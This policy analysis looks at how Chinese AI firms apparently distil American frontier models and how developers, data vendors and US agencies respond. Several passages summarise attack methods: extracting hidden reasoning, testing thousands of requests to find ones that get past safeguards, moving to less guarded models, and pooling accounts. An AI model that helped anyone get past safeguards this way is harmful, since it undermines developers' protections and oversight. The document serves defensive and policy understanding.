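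Anthropic has also made it harder to recover from a ban. Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved encrypted reasoning from Claude in one session and recovered the text in another. On four recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or an account linked to it, can now use it. When Anthropic closes an account, the distiller may lose any reasoning it has not yet decoded, even if it moves to a second pool of accounts.

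Mass closures inevitably affect people who were not distilling. Most customers of a transfer station are breaking Anthropic's regional rules, so the company has grounds to remove them, but it can also remove people by mistake. In *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa describes a startup founder in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code, without knowing why, shortly after Anthropic announced its identity checks.

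### Payment controls

Payment details can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods when it investigated DeepSeek's accounts for its February report. A developer can refuse cards linked to earlier fraud or limit how many accounts use one card, which forces a reseller to keep finding new cards.

Anthropic has also resumed charging for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. According to Wallstreetcn, the charges resumed on September 24, and accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. The charges discourage users from trying different requests until one gets through. One Chinese AI company had tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

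The charge is unlikely to deter a large company. If 12,000 blocked requests were each billed as 2,000 output tokens at $15 per million tokens, the total would be $360. If the account uses a stolen card, someone else may pay it. The usage limits are probably more effective, because a distiller cannot pay to exceed them and would need another account.

American developers cannot control the Chinese end of the market, where customers pay transfer stations through WeChat or Alipay. The Chinese government could intervene because, according to Qian, Chinese law requires AI services to register and most transfer stations do not. But she sees little sign that the government wants to stop Chinese developers from using American models.

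If these controls raise resellers' costs, students and hobbyists will probably leave before AI companies do, because they have less money and can use Chinese models instead. That could still weaken the networks by removing some of the revenue and ordinary traffic that support them.

### Moving to a less protected model

A distiller can also respond to tighter controls by switching to a different model. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. After the safeguards degraded its results, its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker, according to Anthropic. In October, Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to build similar defenses, warning that distillers would otherwise move to less protected models. Resellers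 make switching easy because a service like MiniMax's alleged shell company sells access to more than one developer's models.

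## Model outputs obtained without an account

Account bans, identity checks and action against resellers all depend on the developer seeing who sends prompts to its model. But an AI company can also train on prompts and answers that somebody else has collected, which it can download for free, buy, or gather from the open web. It can also generate new ones with an open-weight model distilled from the developer's model.

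### Public datasets

People began publishing their conversations with commercial models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ShareGPT, a website with a browser extension, let users post ChatGPT conversations as public pages. In early 2023, the academic research group LMSYS trained an open chatbot, Vicuna, on about 70,000 of them. LMSYS then let the public use 25 models on its website and released a million of the conversations. To build the WildChat dataset, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI paid to run a free chatbot on OpenAI's models and asked users for permission to publish what they wrote.

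OpenThoughts3 is a dataset of reasoning traces that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced in response to questions in mathematics, coding and science.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the outputs | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (2023) | About 90,000 conversations in one common copy | ChatGPT | Varies by copy; some uploaders waived all rights |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | 1 million conversations | 25 commercial and open models | Custom; commercial use allowed, passing it on forbidden |
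| WildChat (2024, enlarged 2025) | 1 million conversations, later about 3.2 million | OpenAI models | ODC-By; any use with credit |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million examples | QwQ-32B | Apache 2.0; almost any use |

The conversation datasets are a poor substitute for access to a current frontier model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the average conversation has two answers of about 215 tokens each:

1 million × 2 × 215 = 430 million tokens

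That is less than 0.3 percent of the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the campaigns in Anthropic's February report. The teacher models are also old, and many of the conversations are with Vicuna itself. Ordinary chats rarely include the long coding sessions that MiniMax and Moonshot wanted.

### How much data a student needs

Even a small dataset can be valuable if it is well chosen. In *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025), a Stanford-led team fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam for strong American high school students, the original Qwen model solved 8 problems and the fine-tuned one solved 15. It solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer.

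The team had first collected 59,000 examples from Gemini and then selected the 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A student model trained on a random 1,000 solved only 11 problems, while one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. The selected examples worked nearly as well as the whole pool on this test, with a difference of one problem. Finding them still took 59,000 requests rather than 1,000, so a developer watching for unusual volume would have had more to notice. The team then published the 1,000 examples, so anyone can now train on that Gemini reasoning without sending Google a prompt.

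Qwen had already learned a great deal of mathematics before this training, and the examples probably taught it mostly to reason at greater length. Guha and colleagues later found in *OpenThoughts* (2025) that student models kept improving as the number of examples rose to 1.2 million, and a student with only 7 billion parameters scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out an ability that a strong model already has, but they are unlikely to teach a weaker model everything its teacher can do.

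Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and work by autonomous agents, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it did not say how many fewer. It also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a website that removed every dangerous conversation from a public dataset would not remove the whole risk.

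### Purchased transcripts

Transcripts from a reseller or an app can be much more recent than a public dataset, and they record people doing real work. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which logged the sessions and sold them. Anthropic's account supports what Chinese developers told Qian about transfer stations selling their customers' conversations, at least for one named buyer. Anthropic did not name the vendors or disclose the price or number of transcripts.

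Anthropic probably learned of the purchases because SenseTime was careless. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have let Anthropic's investigators see details of the operation. A buyer that used another model for this work would not give Anthropic that evidence. Martindale (2026) suggested in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks might be simple enough to stop, but described bought conversations as an "elusive vector".

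Developers can still make the transcripts less useful. Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning before it responds, so a buyer of the transcript gets the summary instead of the full reasoning. This protection works even if the developer can't identify the buyer or doesn't know about the sale. But the transcript still contains the final answers, code and actions, which are also valuable training data.

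### Text on the web and open-weight teachers

Some AI companies collect rival models' outputs unintentionally, because they train new models on huge quantities of web text, much of which now comes from chatbots. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have learned to do so from web text, so this behavior alone is weak evidence of distillation.

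NSA, CISA and FBI reject the innocent explanation for DeepSeek and describe an organized campaign to train its R1 and V3 models. They say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. This makes the agencies' account harder to rely on for the origins of R1, though it does not show that the campaign never happened.

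Open-weight models offer a more deliberate route. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, a company that trains on K2's answers indirectly gains some of GPT-4o's abilities. The company can run K2 on its own computers, with no usage limits and nobody monitoring its prompts. It can also train on K2's probabilities for every token, which a commercial API would normally withhold. The main limit is that K2 may have learned only part of what GPT-4o could do.

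DeepSeek itself generated about 800,000 training examples with R1 and its other models and used them to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. The s1 team switched from Gemini's reasoning traces to R1's and got a stronger student model. Because R1 has a permissive license, the switch also avoided the contractual problem that comes with Gemini.

Licenses like R1's complicate some of the accusations on both sides. The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released that model in 2025 under a license that allows almost any use. Moonshot needed no account to run it and broke no obvious rule by training on its answers. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's countercharge that US companies distilled Chinese models. If those models were R1 or others with similar licenses, the US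 companies had permission.

### American companies that sell training data

Chinese developers also buy training data openly from American suppliers. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". This finding groups the extraction, which involved fraud, with the data sales, which appear to be mostly legal.

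The report estimates these sales, purchases by the six largest Chinese AI companies from American data-labeling firms, at about $500 million a year. The figure comes from Forbes, and the committees present it as reported but not confirmed by them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) adds that the total includes many kinds of service and that no separate estimate exists for training environments, the most specialized product.

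A training environment is a simulated workplace in which an AI agent practices a task and a program checks the result. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a recent project for which the vendor Mercor hired 256 professionals, including former bankers, consultants and lawyers, to build imitation companies with internal files and working software. A realistic copy of a workplace messaging system costs around $300,000. Dagher also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote that another vendor, Surge, sold Moonshot and Z.ai environments that greatly improved two of their models.

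If the $500 million figure is roughly right, Chinese companies' annual spending on this data is 80 to 1,000 times the list price of the outputs in Anthropic's February report. Spending is a crude measure of usefulness, because human experts cost far more than tokens. Still, the comparison makes it harder to attribute a Chinese model's progress to distillation alone.

Most of this data is not model output in the ordinary sense, since people design the tasks and the tests. But Dagher reports that vendors now use frontier models to generate data and judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor spends more on tokens than on its staff. A Chinese customer could therefore legally buy a product that contains some of an American model's output. Whether the vendor broke the model developer's terms would depend on what it sold and what it knew about the customer's plans.

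### WildChat's path to a foreign developer

The WildChat dataset is a useful test of the available rules because each step in its production is public. A person opens the Allen Institute's free chatbot, agrees to let the institute publish the conversation, and asks for help with a program. The institute's software forwards the question to GPT-4 through the institute's OpenAI account. Identity checks would not flag that account because it belongs to a known, paying research organization.

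Publishing answers from OpenAI's models does not by itself breach the company's ban on training competing models. OpenAI could add a ban on publishing or selling logs, or copy Anthropic's ban on helping others train competing models. Under either ban, OpenAI would have to learn of a sale from a source other than the app's traffic, which is the same whether the app sells its logs or deletes them. The terms also would not bind anyone who later received the logs.

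The institute then releases the conversations under the ODC-By license, which requires only that users credit the source. An AI company in Beijing can use them on those terms like anyone else. A stricter license might not make much difference. LMSYS makes people who use LMSYS-Chat-1M agree to follow each model developer's terms, forbids them to share the dataset, and reserves the right to make them delete it. But LMSYS cannot inspect a company's servers in Beijing, and it has no agreement with someone who gets a copy from a third party.

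Hugging Face, the American website that hosts WildChat, has more practical control over downloads. It lets uploaders require users to log in, share their contact details and wait for approval, and it can remove a dataset. A rule requiring it to screen downloads from China would add little, however, because China has blocked the site since 2023. Chinese developers reach its contents through mirror sites, and Alibaba runs a similar platform, ModelScope, where users can post copies. Removing WildChat from Hugging Face would mostly inconvenience people who have not yet downloaded it, including the researchers it was meant for.

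US data law does not stop the final download either. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, but it excludes data already lawfully available to the public through open repositories. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 applies to data brokers that provide data in return for something of value, but the Allen Institute releases WildChat for free.

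### If someone sold the same conversations

If a company had kept WildChat private and sold it to the developer in Beijing, the Justice Department's program could have applied, but only to the personal data. Dagher points out that the program expressly excludes data that does not relate to an individual, which covers much of what AI companies buy. For ordinary identifiers, such as account details linked to network addresses, the program applies only above a threshold of 100,000 people in the United States. The first version of WildChat came from about 205,000 network addresses around the world, so it might well fall below that threshold. The seller could also delete the identifiers, since a buyer who wants good answers to coding questions doesn't need them.

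The 2024 act has no such threshold, and it counts private communications as sensitive. But it is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot is a private communication. The act also defines a data broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned, so an app that records its own users' chats may fall outside the definition. Both laws protect people in the United States, so a transfer station in China that sells its Chinese customers' sessions with Claude to SenseTime probably breaks neither.

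Dagher proposes extending the Justice Department's program to AI training data. The government would forbid American vendors to sell to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who owned the customer and what it planned to train, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. These checks are more realistic for data vendors than for API providers with millions of accounts, because vendors have a handful of large customers. By one count, four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. Existing law also offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, which could appeal to some of the tens of thousands of contractors who work for these companies.

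The proposal would do less about transcripts like WildChat. The program rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president forbid transactions that threaten national security. The Berman Amendment exempts trade in "informational materials" from the act. Dagher would avoid this exemption by regulating only data made to a customer's specifications and leaving public datasets alone. A training environment built for Moonshot fits that description well. A ready-made archive of conversations, which a vendor could sell unchanged to several buyers, looks more like the material the amendment protects.

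Chinese developers could also turn to data suppliers elsewhere. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies and found that China itself had "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Dagher takes this as a reason to cut off the American supply. But he also cites CNAS's finding that Chinese companies harvest American models' outputs because their own data industry is immature. If so, a ban on legal sales could give them more reason to distill.

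## Sharing threat information between developers and government

Developers can do little about model outputs that third parties sell or share with each other. Distillers also divide their traffic to American models among several companies, so no single developer sees all of it. Developers have therefore begun to share threat information with each other and with the government. They do so cautiously, partly because they are competitors and partly because the main law protecting such exchanges expires on December 11, 2026.

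### Three providers and one campaign

Suppose a distiller sends 30,000 requests a day, divided equally among three providers. Each provider investigates a customer only if it sends more than 15,000 a day:

30,000 ÷ 3 = 10,000 requests per provider

Suppose a customer spreads its usage across three providers and stays well below the limit at each, so none of them acts. If the providers shared their records, they would find that the customer's total usage was twice the limit. All three could be selling Claude, since Anthropic found fraudulent accounts on cloud platforms as well as its own API.

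A provider could instead lower its limit to 9,000 requests. That would catch this campaign without any sharing, but the provider would also have to investigate every honest customer who exceeded the limit, and the distiller could evade the limit by adding a fourth provider and sending 7,500 requests to each.

Comparing customer records is harder than adding up the numbers. The distiller will probably use a different name at each provider, so the providers need another clue to connect the accounts, such as a payment card. They also have to share clues about customers none of them suspects yet, because nobody in this example is above the limit. An honest software company that uses all three providers could produce the same total, so a high total is a reason to investigate a customer but not to ban one.

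Sharing is simpler once one provider has found suspicious activity. If the distiller had sent 16,000 requests to the first provider and 7,000 to each of the other two, the first would have investigated, and the others could have used its findings to trace the remaining 14,000.

### What providers can usefully share

| Information | What a match can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | The same server is behind accounts at several providers | Many people can share an address, and it may later pass to someone else |
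| Payment details | One card pays for apparently unrelated accounts | The card may be stolen, so its owner may be a victim |
| Registration patterns | Accounts have similar names, email addresses or opening dates | Honest customers can look alike too |
| Prompts and methods | Several accounts use the same template or trick | Prompts can contain private work, and methods can reveal a developer's defenses |

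Companies can compare some of these details without exchanging them. Each company runs its customers' card numbers through the same scrambling function and shares only the resulting codes. If two companies have the same code, the same card was used at both. The function needs a secret key, because otherwise an outsider could scramble every possible card number and look up the codes. Every participant holds the key and could do this, so the method gives less protection against them.

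Descriptions of extraction methods stay useful longer than account details, because a reseller can replace a closed account within hours, while a method for extracting reasoning works until the developer blocks it. When Claude's safeguards degraded Zhipu's results, Zhipu employees turned to another American company's model. A quick warning from Anthropic might have helped that company prepare.

### The Frontier Model Forum

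Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The exchange was still limited at that point. According to Just Security, which cites Bloomberg's reporting, the companies were unsure what existing antitrust guidance allowed them to share. Anthropic said in February that other companies had confirmed some of its attributions, so the companies had some contact even before April. They have not published how many campaigns they found through the forum, so it is hard to judge how much the exchange has achieved.

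### Channels to the government

Developers also go to the government directly. OpenAI's February memo to a House committee and Anthropic's June letter to senators were attempts to influence policy, and neither would help engineers block accounts immediately. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a voluntary process for companies in its industry partnership to report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems (CISA, 2025). The White House promised in April 2026 to share intelligence about distillation with developers, and the House bill on model extraction would create a confidential channel for developers' reports.

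The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banking, health care and other industries already have such centers, where companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The plan gave the job jointly to Homeland Security, the national cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's AI standards center, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

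Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the center as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready. There is no sign that it has opened since. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing centers instead. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that approach, but a center that already had members and procedures could have started sooner.

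In July 2026 the White House announced another group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group does not fill the gap, because it covers software vulnerabilities rather than customers who lie about who they are. CISA's position is also uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the agency had no part in the administration's new AI task force, and experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

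### Whether rivals may share at all

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Just Security, narrow sharing about distillation would probably pass this test. But companies would have to analyze each exchange separately, and a company that loses a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damages. This gives cautious lawyers good reason to limit what their companies share.

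In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry about sharing information on hacking. In a joint statement, the agencies concluded that antitrust law is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of a threat, such as the signature of a malicious program, are very different from prices or business plans.

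That reasoning applies less clearly to distillation, because a provider that describes a suspicious customer may also reveal how much the customer buys and what it is building, which a competitor would like to know. The statement also gives only the two agencies' view, so it does not prevent a customer or rival from suing.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which authorizes companies to share threat information with the government and each other and protects them from liability for doing so, including under antitrust law (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). The act also restricts regulators' use of the information and its release under the Freedom of Information Act (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*).

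Whether the act covers distillation is less clear. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of defeating a security control. A network of fake accounts or a prompt that extracts hidden reasoning plausibly qualifies. But the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service, so someone who distills Claude through a personal subscription in their own name might fall outside it. A company with an honest commercial account is harder to classify, because the exclusion refers only to consumer terms but the company has not obviously attacked anything.

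Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said Congress should still update them to include "things like distillation attacks".

### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 first expired on September 30, 2025, and had lapsed twice by November 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress renewed it through September 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*), then extended it only to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*,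 2026).

A longer renewal has support from both parties and the administration. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, will support a long extension only if it includes new limits on government pressure over online speech. On November 1, thirty-five business groups asked the bill's negotiators to adopt the House version.

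People in the industry disagree about how much the interruptions matter. Denis Calderone, a security executive, said some organizations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, but that uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Both could be right. A bank that has shared threat data for a decade can probably manage a short lapse, but AI developers are only beginning to share information about distillation, so they resemble the new organizations Daniel described.

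The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a new statement confirming that narrow cooperation against distillation raises no antitrust concern. In Just Security, a member of the institute argues that Congress should then write the same protection into law, since a later administration could change the statement. The statement would be the quicker remedy because the agencies could issue it without waiting for the dispute over Paul's amendment to end.

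The Department of Homeland Security has revived a separate forum for companies that run critical infrastructure. Its predecessor protected executives from antitrust and regulatory exposure when they discussed incidents with each other, but the new charter omits those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

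### The advisory of September 8, 2026

The government's most detailed contribution so far is the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which names six Chinese companies. It gives each developer a summary of what happened at the others, the kind of information the three providers in the example lacked.

| Company | Period given | Models distilled | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agents for R1 and V3 |
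| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

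According to the agencies, the companies reached these models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, transfer stations, and aggregators that automatically hide details about the user. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies matched most of the distillation activity to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and identified four tactics that the catalog did not include. StepFun, for example, pooled its employees' accounts and balanced the traffic among them. Other tactics included a central system for routing requests to different models, software that removed identifying details, and a method for choosing the cheapest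 route. The agencies' warning signs include similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of requests on a single topic.

The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious prompts, accounts and usage. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, for instance by reducing the depth of the reasoning or changing the style. They advised doing this without telling the distillers, who would otherwise switch accounts. However, the agencies report that the Chinese companies test answers for signs of such countermeasures, so the changes may not stay secret for long.

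The third recommendation is to compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who would organize this or what legal protection participants would have. Five months after Bloomberg reported the exchange among developers, the government was urging companies to share more but had not resolved the doubt that was holding them back.

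### How well the evidence holds up

The agencies' case against DeepSeek has a problem with dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train them, but at least eight of those came out later:

- Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- GPT-5
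- Grok 4

DeepSeek cannot have trained the original R1 on answers from models that did not exist yet. NSA, CISA and FBI may have meant to include later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times. That would explain some of the list, but the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period they give.

The only models on the list that could have been teachers for the original R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini", which is not the name of an OpenAI model. None of these was a reasoning model, and the list omits o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time and the more obvious teacher. The advisory therefore gives little support to the claim that DeepSeek built R1's reasoning by distilling American models, although DeepSeek may have done so.

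The list for Moonshot also contains a careless duplication. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on it, but two of the entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the official name and nickname of the same Google model.

Anthropic's February report had already described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for Claude to narrate its reasoning. The government document does not independently confirm these details unless the agencies checked the underlying logs. Other details are new, such as StepFun's pooled accounts and MiniMax's attempts to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. These suggest that the agencies had further logs or intelligence, but the agencies did not publish any. Readers depend most on the agencies' word for the claims about StepFun, because Anthropic's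 February and September reports accuse the other five companies but not StepFun.

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But their total of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is vague, and the volume a company collects does not show how much its models improved. A better test would compare similar models trained with and without outputs from American models.

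They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure is certainly incomplete, since by DeepSeek's own account it excludes earlier research. The distilled data may have been a small part of what is missing, however. If DeepSeek had collected as much for V3 as Anthropic counted in its February report, the upper estimate would be 3.75 billion tokens:

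3,750 million tokens × $15 per million = $56,250

That is about 1 percent of $5.6 million. The agencies did not estimate the real amount, which could be much larger because they accuse DeepSeek of distilling several developers' models.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, saying only that it was likely aware of the activity. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this is a weaker accusation than saying the state directed it, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence even for awareness. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

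Despite these faults, the advisory is useful for detection. An engineer can use its description of StepFun's methods to recognize a pool of accounts, whether or not the agencies are right about R1. The errors matter more if officials use it to justify penalties.

### Customers' data

Prompts are often the best evidence of distillation, but they can also be the most private information a provider holds. For example, the requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude included an engineer's internal code and live credentials. If Anthropic had passed those prompts to another developer or the FBI as evidence against Moonshot, it would have exposed the employer's data to a third organization, after Moonshot and Anthropic itself.

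The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat before they share an indicator. This rule works well for a malicious program, which usually has nothing to do with a particular customer. In a distillation case, the name, card and address on an account may be the indicator, and they may belong to someone whose card was stolen or who rented out their identity. The act allows the government to use shared information to investigate fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets as well as cyberattacks.

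A lapse in the 2015 act would also make it less clear what providers may share. While in force, the act overrides restrictions on disclosing threat indicators, including any under the Stored Communications Act. That law limits when companies that handle the public's communications may disclose them, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI services. Providers could reduce the legal risk by exchanging only codes and request counts at first, and looking at prompts only after a match gives them a specific reason.

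### When one provider's suspicion becomes everyone's

Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose that a million honest customers each use all three providers, and that each provider wrongly bans 1 percent of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a customer loses all three accounts is one in a million:

1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1 customer

If every provider automatically copies the others' bans, a single mistake is enough:

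1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99³) = 29,701 customers

In practice, providers look for similar signs, so their mistakes would overlap and the difference would be smaller. But a customer banned by one developer can normally turn to a competitor, and automatically copying bans between developers removes that option.

Automatic copying would be risky for the providers too. The 2015 act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. A developer that sends its rivals a suspicious card code and lets them decide what to do is therefore safer than a group that agrees to enforce a common blacklist. The concern is greatest when the suspect is a competitor. An American startup could lose access to all the leading models because companies it hopes to compete with accused it of breaking the ban on training rival models.

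Providers can limit the damage by sharing their evidence along with their suspicions, deleting old network addresses, and letting customers appeal. The agencies' advice to secretly degrade answers would undermine appeals, because a customer who does not know that three providers are giving it worse answers has no reason to file one.

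## Export controls, sanctions and diplomacy

Sharing threat information helps developers defend their models, but a distiller that gets caught loses only its accounts. The US executive branch can impose heavier penalties by putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, or by freezing its assets under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law. Officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation and threatened them with sanctions, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign that the government has listed or sanctioned any company for distillation itself.

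### The April memorandum

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it described industrial-scale campaigns, mostly by entities based in China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract capabilities from American models.

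The office's director, Michael Kratsios, promised to tell American AI companies who was trying to distill their models and how, to help the companies coordinate with each other, and to develop best practices with them. He also promised to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable", according to Just Security's quotation from the memo.

That wording does not commit the government to any particular penalty. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, criticized NSTM-4 for not naming a legal authority that agencies would use against offenders and for ignoring advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

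Kratsios wrote that as defenses against distillation improve, companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. This may be true of a company's next model, but a finished model keeps working after its developer loses access to the model it was distilled from.

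On April 24, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Other governments' help could matter because much of the access runs through third countries. For example, most of the accounts Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. There is no public record of what any of these governments agreed to do.

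A presidential memo in June directed senior officials, including the defense secretary and the director of the NSA, to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying, GovExec (2026) reported.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said K3 performed near the frontier but trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

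On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). The next day, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that US rules already bar the sale of those chips to Chinese companies.

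Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Bessent's remark would be more persuasive if he meant hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, because a student model can pick these up from its teacher. But he may have meant weaker evidence, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude. The government does not appear to have published a test that outsiders could repeat.

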